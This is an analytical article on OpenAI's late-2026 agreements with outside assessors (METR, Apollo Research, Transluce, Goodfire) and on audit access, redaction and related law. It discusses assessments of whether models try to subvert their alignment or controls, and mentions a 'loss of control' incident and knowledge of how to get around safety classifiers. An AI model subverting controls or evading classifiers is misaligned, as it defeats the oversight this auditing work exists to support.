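In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent assessors would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run, and sets its own priorities within those limits. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. OpenAI and METR also plan a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't agreed on its scope.

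In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI has turned this into four claims for Apollo Research to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
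3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI could detect this.

This is closer to an audit than most evaluations of frontier AI are, because it starts from stated claims. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies generally don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Even these four claims differ in how well an assessor can check them. A single transcript could refute the third claim, but proving it is much harder. If Apollo Research read 3,000 random transcripts and found no attempt, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of attempts, which still allows up to 1,000 attempts in a million runs.

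Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, selected tests and many old transcripts. OpenAI uses at least one of the models only internally. Transluce can't publish results about such models, but it will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The six weeks run into January, so the public report will not appear before 2027.

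Goodfire, which studies the internal computation of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and that seems right. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

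The arrangements compare as follows:

| Assessment | Scope | Material | Interviewees | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies | Risks from agents used internally | Best internal models and non-public information | Companies supplied the information | Companies could remove their own non-public information | No company approval, but companies could leave silently |
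| METR, research speed at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research | Scores, computing power, surveys, code records | About 15 key staff, with some topics excluded | Any non-public information | METR can say whether findings depend on redacted evidence |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow categories | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions |
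| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Code, data, training results, checkpoints | OpenAI selects them, and Apollo Research can suggest names | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Two reports |
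| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts | OpenAI approves them | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, without results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Not specified | Not specified | Some lessons |

METR's embedded team at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because it can search for records itself and examine the company's practices as well as its models. The assessors at OpenAI are probably nearer to AAL-1. They should be able to establish which checkpoints they tested, but OpenAI decides which models, tests and periods they examine, so they will struggle to say what they haven't seen.

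### Who chooses the people and the questions?

Critics of the OpenAI agreements object mainly to OpenAI's control over assessors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and decide which OpenAI staff the assessor speaks to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Transluce confirmed in its own announcement that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce embeds there. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

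In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Some employees will probably not make contact.

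The choice of interviewees can determine whether an assessor learns of a problem. Suppose 200 employees work on a training run, and 10 of them know that someone switched off a monitor for a week. An assessor who interviews 15 of the 200 at random has a 55% chance of reaching at least one of the 10. With 50 interviews, the chance rises to 95%. But if the assessor must choose from a company list that omits those 10, the chance is zero, however many people on it the assessor interviews. The company may have omitted them without intending to hide the lapse, for example because they all work on a security team that it keeps off the list for confidentiality.

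Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar objections. Mowshowitz reports that all three were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that the official reason for their dismissal was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's public promise, nobody had a good answer.

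The published terms support the dismissed employees' main point that the access falls short of the promise, though the employees have a reason to criticise their former employer. Mowshowitz leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but worries that they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees may not know exactly what the three had shared.

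OpenAI replied to the criticism of its terms by saying that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both companies choose their own assessors. Companies generally choose their financial auditors too, but a financial auditor works to a published standard and has to report if managers withhold evidence. OpenAI's four assessors each have different terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Transluce takes no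 payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Even generous access is of limited use without enough auditors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. At the reading speed assumed earlier, six people would need about five years of full-time work to read the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called it the best news he had seen all week.

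### Security, rivals and the assessors' answer

The companies have real secrets to protect. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers learns how to get around those classifiers, and Charnock and colleagues note that this knowledge could help attackers if it leaked. Log probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

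Some of these risks have ordinary remedies. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, a record of every file an evaluator opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away. OpenAI used similar precautions in its earlier pilot with METR and Redwood Research, whose staff had escorts and used company devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These measures take employees' time, so a company might appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation.

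Publication is harder to solve. A source told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, had to judge how quickly AI is speeding up research. That required knowing which methods worked and how much computing power Anthropic used, which a competitor would also want to know. The redactions leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence behind it, though the company's reason for them is plausible and people who worry about the pace of AI development might even welcome them.

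Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Transluce's agreement provides for reporting to the board but not to regulators. Reporting to the board should help if employees have hidden a problem from it, but less if the board already knows and prefers to say nothing.

Assessors have also negotiated the right to disclose the limits of their assessments. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will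 report what it asked for and which requests OpenAI declined. In the earlier monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose redactions.

Apollo Research can publish something an OpenAI employee says only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it in a statement. This would apply if, for example, an engineer mentioned that a monitor had missed a week of activity. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and it also discourages OpenAI from staying silent. A refusal will be more informative if OpenAI readily attests to harmless facts, because readers can then be fairly sure that it doesn't refuse routinely.

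### What law adds

Companies can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily, so laws could make a large difference. The most direct rule is Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested don't show whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

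For such an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore choose the assessors and the questions, which no private assessor has been able to do. But Article 92 covers model evaluations and doesn't mention interviews with staff. It also lets the Commission investigate without requiring it to audit every model regularly.

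Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual audits. Under a yearly requirement, a company can't choose to skip an audit, but it could comply with a narrow review unless auditors also have a right of access to records and staff. New York's hiring law shows that requiring companies to commission audits can easily produce very little evidence.

California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. The 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. A register of auditors could make it harder for a company to hire a careless one, and certification could give companies a reason to cooperate. Neither measure would by itself enable an auditor to check which version of a model ran or whether the logs are complete. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors"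 that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so assessors can't use it to force a company to open its files. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access.

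American authorities can also demand existing records. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see the unredacted METR report. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". In such a lawsuit, the court can order a company to hand over the kind of internal messages that OpenAI's four assessors can't read.
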